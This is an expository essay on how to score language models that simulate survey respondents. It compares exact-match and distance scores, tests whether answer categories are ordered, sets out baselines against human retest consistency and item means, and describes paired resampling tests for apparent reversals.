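Another argument for categories is that the direction of an opinion matters more than its strength. In a referendum, people who agree strongly and people who merely agree vote the same way. But on a five-point item, mistaking "disagree" for "agree" is a two-step error, the same as mistaking "neither" for "agree strongly".

This is a reason to merge categories rather than use exact match, which gives no credit to an answer that gets only the direction right. Merging needs care around the midpoint. *The DREEM, part 2*, a study of a questionnaire for osteopathy students, allows "strongly disagree" to be merged with "disagree", because both express disagreement, but does not allow either to be merged with the neutral answer. *Male Choice Hypothesis* criticises a series of studies on mate choice that labelled only the ends of a five-point scale and counted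 the unlabelled midpoint as agreement, which made support for the studies' hypothesis look stronger than it was.

People also differ in how they use a scale. *Investigating the functioning of a middle category* analysed a personality questionnaire with a statistical model that allows for hidden groups of respondents. For most of the questionnaire's scales, a model with two groups fitted the data better than a model with one. The groups differed most consistently in their use of the middle answer, which most people almost never chose and a minority chose much more often.

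Such habits affect both scores. Suppose two people oppose a policy equally, but one answers 5 because they habitually use the ends of the scale, while the other answers 4. A model that answers 4 for both is right about both opinions. Exact match counts its answer for the first person as completely wrong, whereas MAE counts it as one step off. If the model answers 2 for both, it is equally wrong about each person's opinion, but MAE counts an error of three steps for the first person and two for the second. Merging the scale into three categories gives the two people the same score in both cases.

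### Testing whether answers are in order

Researchers can use item response theory to test whether answer options follow the expected order. The theory estimates a person's position $\theta$ on an underlying trait or opinion from their answers to several items. The choice of model matters because some models already assume that the options follow this order.

The graded response model, introduced by the psychologist Fumiko Samejima in the 1960s, is one of these. It resembles the ordered-probit model described earlier but estimates a position for each person. The probability of an answer in category $k$ or higher is

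$$P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_k)}}$$

where $a$ is how sharply the item separates people and $b_k$ is the boundary below category $k$. Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, explains that this amounts to a yes/no model at every cut-point, with the same $\theta$ in each. People who answer 4 or higher are a subset of those who answer 3 or higher, so the boundaries always come out in order. If "neither" is in the wrong place, the model can fit badly, but it cannot move the category.

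Darrell Bock's nominal response model of 1972 leaves the order open. It gives each category its own slope $a_k$ and intercept $c_k$:

$$P(Y=k) = \frac{e^{a_k\theta+c_k}}{\sum_h e^{a_h\theta+c_h}}$$

The intercepts mainly reflect how popular the answers are, and the slopes give their order. When $\theta$ rises by 1, the odds of choosing category $j$ over category $k$ are multiplied by $e^{a_j-a_k}$, so people who choose an answer with a larger slope tend to be higher on the trait. The researcher fits the model and checks whether the slopes rise from the first answer to the last.

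Murray, Booth and Molenaar (2016), in *When Middle Really Means "Top" or "Bottom"*, applied Bock's model to 158 items of the 16PF5, a personality questionnaire, using samples of 10,261 Americans and 1,212 Britons. Each item has a low answer, a "?" and a high answer, which researchers usually score 0, 1 and 2. Their estimates for two items in the American sample give the following probabilities.

| Item | Answer | Slope | $\theta=-2$ | $\theta=0$ | $\theta=2$ |
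|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Low | −1.30 | 91% | 54% | 9% |
| | ? | −0.67 | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| | High | 0 | 5% | 38% | 86% |
| Openness to Change | Low | −0.57 | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| | ? | −1.29 | 24% | 4% | Under 1% |
| | High | 0 | 36% | 71% | 90% |

On the Sensitivity item, people near the average are more likely than others to choose "?", as expected of a middle answer, although it is never the most likely choice. On the Openness item, the least open people are the most likely to choose "?". Its slope ranks it below the low answer, so scoring it 1, above the low answer, gets the order wrong.

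The "?" was out of order on 22 of the 158 items in the American sample and on 50 in the British one. No item in either sample had a "?" that was both in order and the most likely answer at some level of the trait. The items with an out-of-order "?" often differed between the samples, though they included all 14 Openness items in both. On the Warmth scale, "?" behaved as the lowest answer on eight items in the American sample and as the highest on one in the British. The American results deserve more weight, because the sample is much larger and because the published fit statistics for three British scales are identical to the American ones. The questionnaire told people to avoid "?" where possible, so a labelled middle answer might work better.

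Sparse data can also produce an unexpected order. *Measuring Comprehensive, General Health Literacy in the General Adult Population* applied Bock's model to answers from 17 countries to 12 questions about how easy people find it to get and use health information. The categories were out of order on all 12 questions in Portugal and on 11 in Ireland, although "difficult" clearly lies between "very difficult" and "easy". At least two thirds of the Portuguese respondents chose "easy" on every question, and in several countries fewer than 1% chose "very difficult" on some questions. Slopes for such rare answers are imprecise, so some of the disorder may be due to chance.

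Comparing answers with something else known about the respondents gives a rougher check. Vista (2018), in *Measuring religious morality using very limited poll responses*, studied a Pew survey that asked Americans whether abortion is morally acceptable, morally wrong or not a moral issue. Interviewers also recorded "depends on the situation". Vista assumed the order acceptable, not a moral issue, depends, wrong, and included Bock's model to check it. The paper's counts by party allow a simpler test:

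| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats per Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 90 | 34 | 2.6 |
| Not a moral issue | 157 | 68 | 2.3 |
| Depends on the situation | 51 | 28 | 1.8 |
| Morally wrong | 162 | 298 | 0.5 |

The ratio falls in the order Vista assumed, but the first three ratios are so close that their order could be due to chance. The gap before "morally wrong" is much larger. These data therefore support separating "morally wrong" from the rest more strongly than they support a four-step scale.

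Vista also describes an "unfolding" model, for statements that people can disagree with for opposite reasons. Someone who wants more immigration and someone who wants less would both disagree that it should stay at its present level. A model's answer could match either person's exactly but reflect the opposite opinion, and neither exact match nor MAE would detect the difference.

Order can also be a matter of degree. *Signposts on the Path from Nominal to Ordinal Scales* (2026) proposes six indices of how strongly a set of categories is ordered and applies them to 245 data sets. Such indices suit items on which two answers have nearly equal slopes. On one Warmth item, for example, Murray and colleagues estimated slopes of −0.99 for the low answer and −0.95 for "?", which hardly separates the two answers.

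### Disordered thresholds

Many health researchers use the partial credit model, which compares each category only with the one below it:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=k)}{P(Y=k-1)} = \theta-\delta_k$$

The threshold $\delta_k$ is the point on the trait at which the two answers are equally likely. Unlike the boundaries in Samejima's model, these thresholds can be in any order. *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy* (Adams, Wu and Wilson, 2012) describes a long dispute over what disordered thresholds mean. Some researchers take them as evidence that the categories don't work in their intended order. Others think they show only that few people choose one of the categories.

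A numerical example in *Ordered Categories Disordered Thresholds* (2014) supports the view that a rarely chosen category is enough to disorder an item's thresholds. One five-category item has ordered thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and another has disordered thresholds of −3, 1, −1 and 3. At $\theta=0$, the formula gives the middle answer a probability of 56% on the first item and 15% on the second. On both items, people who choose a higher category are still higher on the trait on average. The document compares the categories to the rings of an archery target, where few arrows land between two rings of nearly the same size, but one ring is still inside the other.

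Thresholds can also be in order when the categories are not. *Category Disordering (disordered categories) vs. Threshold Disordering (disordered thresholds)* gives an example with seven categories in which a coding error swapped the lowest two. The thresholds still rose steadily, from −2.08 to 2.86. The error showed up in the average trait levels, which were higher for people in the category coded 1 (−1.97) than for people in the category coded 2 (−2.18).

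David Andrich, who developed a widely used version of this model, replied in 2013 that Adams and colleagues had misunderstood it and that the order of the thresholds does test the order of the categories. *Method of successive dichotomizations* calls the usual reasoning circular, because researchers who expect ordered thresholds blame the data for any disorder without considering that the model may be wrong. *Application of the Rasch measurement model in rehabilitation research and practice* adds that disorder can arise when answers to one item influence answers to another or the items measure more than one trait.

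For scoring a model's answers, the averages and Bock's slopes are better evidence than the thresholds, because an ordinal distance requires the answers to be in order but doesn't require each one to be popular. By this standard, Murray and colleagues' results count against a three-step scale on the 22 American items with disordered slopes, but not on the other 136, where only the thresholds were out of order.

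Merging adjacent categories often puts the thresholds back in order. *Diagnosing depression in primary care* found disordered thresholds on all ten items of a depression questionnaire with six answers per item. People did not reliably distinguish "slightly less than half of the time" from "slightly more than half of the time". Merging these two answers produced ordered thresholds on every item but did not significantly improve model fit. The two answers are clearly ordered, so a researcher scoring predicted answers has good reason to penalize confusing them only lightly, and no reason to treat all six answers as unrelated categories.

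### What is lost by ignoring the order

The usual objection to categorical scoring is that it discards information. *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* makes this point about marking school test answers as right or wrong.

Robert MacCallum and three colleagues made a related argument in 2002 against splitting numerical scales into "high" and "low". If two variables are normally distributed, splitting one of them at the median reduces their correlation by about 20%. The split separates people just above the median from those just below it and groups them with the highest scorers.

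Exact match also splits a scale in two, separating errors of size zero from all other errors. Zero is a less arbitrary cutoff than the median, but the split still discards information. How much that matters depends on how a change affects the model's answers. In this example, one change mostly makes the misses smaller, and another turns some one-step misses into matches.

| | Exact | Off by one | Off by two | Off by three | MAE |
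|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Shorter misses | 42% | 34% | 18% | 6% | 0.88 |
| More matches | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0.90 |

A researcher comparing separate samples of independent answers needs about 1,000 answers per version with MAE, or 9,500 with exact match, to have an 80% chance of detecting the shorter misses at the 5% significance level. Detecting the extra matches takes about 1,600 answers per version with MAE, or 400 with exact match. Exact match can therefore be the more sensitive score, even though it ignores the size of each miss.

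Putting an answer in the wrong place on a scale can distort scores more than merging it with another answer. Murray and colleagues scored the Openness to Change scale in several simple ways and correlated the results with scores from Bock's model. The correlation was 0.83 with the usual codes of 0, 1 and 2. It rose to 0.95 when they merged "?" with the low answer, where the model's slopes had placed it, and fell to 0.62 when they merged it with the high answer. Treating "?" as missing gave 0.77. Yet every method gave nearly the same correlation with a reasoning test, between 0.19 and 0.21, so checking only that correlation would have missed large differences in how the methods ranked individuals.

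### Refusals and hedged answers in AI evaluations

Researchers evaluating language models have to decide how to handle answers that have no clear place on the scale. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, drop "don't know" and similar codes from the human data separately for each question, which removes between 0.3% and 13.7% of respondents. They use Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ignores order. This avoids a problem with their question about government spending on health insurance, which lists the answers as "increase", "decrease" and "no change". A distance based on the printed order would treat "no change" as further from "increase" than "decrease" is.

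In OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the Wasserstein distance and compare them separately. People refused 1.5% of the time, while text-davinci-003 put 2.0% of its probability on refusing and ada put 17.1%. Ada matched the opinions of moderates better, as described earlier, but text-davinci-003 was much closer to people's refusal rate. Ada's figure probably doesn't reflect reluctance to answer, since a model that picked one of five answer letters at random would refuse 20% of the time.

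When the last answer on the list is a hedge, such as "neither" or "about the same", Santurkar and colleagues give it the average of the other answers' numeric codes. For example, "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad" are coded 1, 2 and 1.5. This is sensible for a neutral opinion but harder to defend for an answer like "not sure", which some Pew questions also list after the ordered answers.

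The placement can determine whether a model appears to have improved. One OpinionQA question asks whether private citizens should be allowed to fly drones near crime scenes or traffic accidents. The options are "should be allowed", "should not be allowed" and "it depends". Suppose people and a model answer as follows.

| | Allowed | Not allowed | It depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 40% | 40% |
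| Model before | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Model after | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Before the change, 30% of the model's answers are "not allowed" when they should be "it depends". Afterwards, 20% are "allowed" when they should be "not allowed". The next table gives the Wasserstein distance, as a share of the largest possible distance, for four ways of treating "it depends".

| Treatment of "it depends" | Before | After | Change |
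|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the other answers | 0.15 | 0.20 | Farther |
| Last on the scale, as printed | 0.15 | 0.10 | Closer |
| A separate category, equally far from both | 0.30 | 0.20 | Closer |
| Left out, like a refusal | 0.11 | 0.33 | Farther |

The printed order is wrong here, but the other treatments are defensible. If "it depends" means that some drone flights should be allowed and others not, it belongs in the middle, and the model got worse. If it means that people haven't made up their minds, a separate category is more reasonable, and the model improved. The model scores as improved when "it depends" is more than two thirds as far from each of the other answers as they are from each other.

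### When to score an item by category

Categorical scoring suits items with no order. It also suits uses where only the exact answer helps, such as a program that asks a different follow-up question for each option.

Treating an item printed as an ordered scale as a set of categories requires evidence that its answers are out of order. The slopes in Bock's nominal response model provide this evidence if the survey has several items on the same subject, enough people chose each answer, and the same disorder appears in a second sample. Many World Values Survey questions have no other items on the same subject. For these, researchers can ask people to place the answer labels along a line, a check that *State of the psychometric methods* describes in a review of health questionnaires. Disordered thresholds alone are not enough evidence. If the answers are in order but unevenly spaced, the item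 is still an ordered scale and needs different step widths.

Often only one answer doesn't fit the order, and the researcher can keep the order of the rest. If that answer is "don't know", the researcher can first score whether the model correctly predicts who will give an opinion, then measure distance among those who do. An ambiguous middle answer is harder to handle, because few surveys ask people what they meant by it. If a model's improvement disappears when the researcher leaves out everyone who chose the middle answer, or moves that answer to another plausible place on the scale, the data don't establish that the model came closer to people's opinions.

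## How guessing and unstable human answers affect each score

To judge whether a score is high, a researcher needs to know what score a model could get with no information about the respondents, and how well people match their own answers when they retake the survey. Both benchmarks differ between exact-match and distance scoring.

### Scores for uninformed answers

In the earlier example, people's answers were spread evenly over five options. Digital twins that guessed at random were off by 1.6 steps on average, and twins that always answered 3 were off by 1.2. Their normalised distance scores are 0.60 and 0.70, although both kinds of twin match only 20% of people. The table adds a case in which people's answers cluster in the middle, with shares of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10.

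| People's answers | Model | Exact match | Normalised distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | Random guesses | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Evenly spread | Always 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Clustered | Random guesses | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Clustered | Always 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A model that cannot distinguish one respondent from another can still get a distance score of 0.80 on an item where an exact-match score of 0.80 would be excellent.

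The gap between the two scores' random-guessing baselines grows with the length of the scale. If people use all $K$ answers equally, random guessing has an exact match of $1/K$ and a normalised distance score of $1-(K+1)/(3K)$. Both are 0.50 on a yes/no question, but on an 11-point scale exact match is 0.09 and the distance score is 0.64.

The baseline can determine whether a model seems to have learned anything. Di Cursi and colleagues had models read 125 people's Facebook posts and fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. Their main baseline, random draws from a population distribution, is easy to beat. If scores are normally distributed, random draws miss by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while always predicting the mean misses by 0.80. On Openness, Google's Gemma had an MAE of 0.49 with a person's posts and 0.47 without any, both well below the 0.68 for random draws.

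### Scoring against answers that change

People do not always give the same answer twice. Suppose they repeat their answer 60% of the time and otherwise move one step along the scale. A model that reproduces everyone's first answer then gets an exact-match score of 0.60 against their second answers. Its average error is 0.4 steps, which gives a distance score of 0.90.

The next table shows what happens to less accurate answers. It assumes people are equally likely to move up or down, whatever the model answered, and ignores the ends of the scale.

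| Model's distance from the first answer | Exact match with the second | Average distance from the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| 1 step | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 steps | 0 | 3.0 |

Instability in human answers turns some exact matches into misses and some one-step misses into matches, which shrinks the difference between the two. It doesn't change the average distance of misses of more than one step, because the shifts up and down cancel out.

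Unstable human answers can hide a gain in exact matches while the rise in average error remains visible. In the first worked example of a reversal, a change to a model raised exact matches from 40 to 50 in 100 but left 20 answers three steps off. If the model were scored against the same people's second answers, exact match would be 36% both before and after the change, but the average error would still rise from 0.76 steps to 1.10.

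A model can also match a person's answers better than the person matches her own. Suppose that, each time she is asked, a woman answers 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Two of her answers match 44% of the time and have an average distance score of 0.84. A model that always answers 4 for her matches 60% of the time and has an average distance score of 0.90, because it gives her typical answer without the random variation.

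### Dividing by people's own consistency

The best-known use of a retest is in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and had the model answer as that person. The participants took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. For each person, Park and colleagues divided the model's exact-match rate by the rate at which the person repeated their own answers.

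In the first version of the paper, the model matched 68.9% of answers and people repeated 81.3% of theirs, which gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) points out that the right baseline for this figure is unclear, because knowing the most common answers to typical survey questions does much better than chance. A later revision by Park and colleagues, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, supplies that baseline. The last column below shows how far each method gets from the most common answer to the retest:

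$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{retest} - \text{baseline}}$$

| Prediction | Exact match | Divided by retest | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 0.44 | – |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
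| Same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Predictions from demographic facts reach 76% of human consistency, which looks fairly useful but is barely better than always guessing the most common answer. Adding interviews closes half the gap between that guess and human consistency. This is a large gain, though smaller than it looks from the 87% score.

Dividing by the retest score makes distance scores look even better. Park and colleagues also predicted five personality traits, each an average of eight to ten items on a scale from 1 to 5. Predicting the sample mean for everyone gave an MAE of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for the model with interviews and survey answers and 0.30 for the retest. As normalised distance scores, these are 0.84, 0.88 and 0.93. The sample mean would reach 91% of human consistency and the model 95%, although the model closed 51% of the gap in error between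 the sample mean and the retest.

In five economic games, such as deciding how much money to share, no prompted model beat the sample mean at predicting people's choices by more than 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale. Models fine-tuned on participants' data had the smallest errors, 0.24 and 0.25 compared with 0.28 for the mean, but they predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

Subtracting the same baseline from two versions of a model, or dividing both by the same retest score, cannot change which version is ahead, so it cannot create or remove a reversal. Dividing each person's score by that person's own retest score can, because it gives more weight to people who often change their answers. Suppose one person repeats 90% of their answers on a retest and another repeats 50%. Version A matches 80% of the first person's answers and 40% of the second's, for an average of 60%. Version B matches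 70% and 48%, for an average of 59%. After dividing by each person's retest score, A averages 0.84 and B averages 0.87, which puts B ahead.

### High distance scores and weak correlations

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions and repeated 88 of the questions in a final wave. They built a digital twin of each person by giving a language model that person's other answers in its prompt. They measured accuracy with the normalised distance score. People scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers. The twins scored 71.7%, or about 88% of the human score, and random guessing alone scored 59.2%, or 72% of it.

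Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. For each outcome, they calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

| Information given to the model | Distance score | Average correlation |
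|---|---|---|
| None (random guesses, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the distance score comes from knowing how people in general answer. Compared with demographic facts, hundreds of personal answers raised the distance score by only 0.002 (not statistically significant, p = 0.37) but raised the correlation by about a third. On one outcome, how much people felt they lacked control, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while the distance score rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

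Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen with two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both. Twins given more information might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order. Every answer is still off by one point, so exact match stays at zero, the distance doesn't change, and neither score reflects the improvement in order.

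In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested how much of these scores depends on information about individuals. Their baseline predicts each person's answer to a question using the average of other people's answers to it. They applied it to the two twin datasets, an American election survey (ANES), and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments compiled by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*.

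They also subtracted each question's average human answer from both the human and the model answers, then squared the correlation between the remainders. A model can't raise this de-meaned $R^2$ just by predicting which questions get high answers on average.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Item-mean accuracy | Model's de-meaned $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 19 new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
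| SocSci210, unseen studies | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |

The item mean beat the language model in all four datasets. On Twin-2K-500 it reached 92.6% of human consistency, compared with 89.0% for the twins in the same reconstruction. The comparison somewhat favors the item mean, which requires human answers to the question being predicted. But it shows that a score near 90% of human consistency is not evidence that a model's predictions reflect anything specific to a particular person.

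Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to check whether inconsistent human answers alone could explain the low de-meaned $R^2$. About 61% of the variation around the item means was stable between occasions, so a perfect predictor could reach an $R^2$ of about 61%. The twins reached 5.3%. After subtracting the item means, people's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.612, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of 37%.

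Among 52 empirical papers that supported using language models in place of human respondents, Ahn and colleagues found six that compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of the six reported an item-mean baseline.

### Baselines for whole distributions

Distances between answer distributions need reference points too. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (Hong, Caldas and Liu, 2025) argues that without a baseline, nobody can say whether an intermediate Wasserstein distance or Kullback-Leibler divergence is large. Two samples from the same population differ by chance, so zero is not a realistic target. If 100 human answers and 100 model answers both come from a population divided evenly among five options, the total variation distance between them will average about 0.11 and the Wasserstein distance about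 0.20 steps.

Hong and colleagues use a permutation test to allow for this. They pool the human and model answers to a question, randomly reassign them to two groups of the original sizes, and recalculate the difference, repeating this many times. If the real difference is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, they conclude that the distributions differ. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on 498 contentious questions and found a difference on at least 75% of them for every demographic group.

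The shuffled differences are a useful baseline, but the number of rejections is a poor measure of progress. With enough answers, the test rejects even trivial differences, so a model's answers can move much closer to people's while the model still fails on every question.

Kolluri and colleagues report reference points for both individual and distributional scores. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on 170 experiments and tested it on 40 others. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trained it to prefer a person's real answer over a different answer from someone with other characteristics.

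| Version | Distance score for individuals | Wasserstein distance (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| Untrained Qwen | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| DPO | 74.0% | 0.181 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen was far better than guessing at predicting individuals' answers but no better at reproducing their distribution. Supervised fine-tuning improved the distributional score but lowered the individual one, while DPO improved both. Kolluri and colleagues say the individual score fell after supervised fine-tuning because a realistic spread of answers can produce larger individual errors, as with the twins that answered at random.

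The estimate of the best achievable Wasserstein distance came from resampling the human answers 100 times and measuring how far each resample fell from the original data, which gave an average of 0.125. This seems too high for a lower limit, because the studies average about 1,900 participants and fewer than six conditions. With over 300 people per condition, resampling should typically produce a distance below 0.03. In a separate test on new conditions of familiar studies, a fine-tuned Llama model reached 0.063, well below the estimated best of 0.090 for that test.

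Ahn and colleagues' results show more directly that fine-tuning can make some predictions worse. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers. For the typical question, this widened the spread of the model's answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the model became worse at predicting how a person's answer to a particular question departs from both the question's average and the person's general tendency to answer high or low. These predictions captured 4.3% of the variation around the question averages before fine-tuning and 1.7% after. In Toubia and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, the share fell from 5.7% to 0.5%.

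Fine-tuning gave GPT-4.1's answers a nearly human spread, but the average gap between model and human item means grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference in means, so it must have averaged at least 20.3 points after fine-tuning.

### Comparing scores across datasets

These baselines change how to read a comparison published in August 2026. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) compares earlier systems with Anacreon, a "mixture of minds" made of 400 models, each fine-tuned on public text from a cluster of similar people. The company Semilattice built Anacreon to simulate small merchants who take card payments.

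| Measure | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance score | Toubia and colleagues | 0.717 |
| Distance score | Kolluri and colleagues | 0.740 |
| Distance score | Peng and colleagues | 0.748 |
| Distance score | Anacreon | 0.775 |
| Exact match | Park and colleagues | 0.657 |
| Exact match | Anacreon | 0.679 |

Dahiya calls Anacreon's distance score the state of the art, but each system answered different questions about different people. Random guessing scored 0.592, 0.612 and 0.629 on the three earlier datasets. That range of 0.037 is larger than Anacreon's lead of 0.027 over the best earlier score, so easier questions alone could account for the lead. In the table's caption, Dahiya describes the scores as "indicative rather than a controlled comparison".

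Anacreon's test may also have been harder in one respect, because it includes most ordered questions twice, once with positive wording and once with negative, so a model cannot do well by always agreeing. If the scale has five points and people's answers flip with the wording, a constant answer can score at most 0.75 on such a pair. That makes 0.775 more impressive than it would be on ordinary questions, but the paper gives no item-mean baseline.

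The lead on exact match is weaker still. Park and colleagues reported 68.9% in their first version and 69.4% in their latest, both above Anacreon's 67.9%. Anacreon's distance score also comes from ordered items and its exact-match score from multiple-choice preferences, so the two scores cannot show whether exact match and distance agree about Anacreon.

### Testing whether a reversal is more than noise

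A reversal requires two changes in opposite directions, and either could be due to chance. Both versions of a model answered the same questions for the same people, so testing each version separately wastes information that a paired comparison would use.

1. For every person and question, subtract the old version's exact-match result (0 or 1) from the new version's, and do the same with the normalised distance scores.
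2. Average each set of differences.
3. Draw a random sample of people and a random sample of questions, both with replacement and of the original sizes, and recalculate the two averages from the matching answers.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each score is its confidence interval.

The data support a reversal if one interval lies entirely above zero and the other entirely below. If the exact-match interval is entirely above zero and the distance interval includes zero, the data show that exact matches increased but not whether the distance score rose or fell.

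Pairing the two versions' answers can greatly reduce the standard error of a change in score, a measure of the change's random variation. Suppose exact match rises from 40% to 42% on 1,000 independent answers because 30 misses become matches and 10 matches become misses. The standard error is 0.6 percentage points if the researcher pairs the answers and 2.2 if the researcher treats the two versions as separate samples. The rise is 3.2 standard errors in the first analysis and 0.9 in the second.

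Resampling questions matters because a prompt may help on some topics and hurt on others. Consider a study with 2,350 people and 31 questions, like the one on persona prompts for American respondents. Suppose a new prompt raises exact match by 0.7 points and changes whether the model is right on 30% of answers. If the 72,850 answers were independent, the standard error would be 0.2 points and the gain would look convincing. But if the true effect varies across questions with a standard deviation of 5 points, the choice of 31 questions alone adds a standard error of 0.9 points, which adding respondents would not reduce.

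Published intervals differ in whether they account for the choice of questions. Park and colleagues resampled both participants and questions when they tested whether simulations built from short self-descriptions lean towards demographic stereotypes, and found a lean of 15.6 points (13.4 to 17.7). Ahn and colleagues resampled only participants. Their interval for the loss after fine-tuning GPT-4.1 was 2.2 to 3.0 points, so the loss would probably recur if other people answered the same questions, but it might not recur with other questions.

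Resampling both people and questions tends to make intervals somewhat too wide, because it counts the noise in single answers more than once. It is unreliable with only a handful of questions, and in that case the researcher should limit the conclusion to those questions. If the model samples its answers at random, the researcher should also run each version several times, since neither kind of resampling measures how much the scores would vary between runs.

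Searching many subgroups for reversals requires a stricter standard. Even if neither score truly changed, up to 5% of comparisons could pass the test for a reversal, or about two of 46 subgroups. A researcher can widen the intervals to account for the number of subgroups, or choose a few subgroups before looking at the results.
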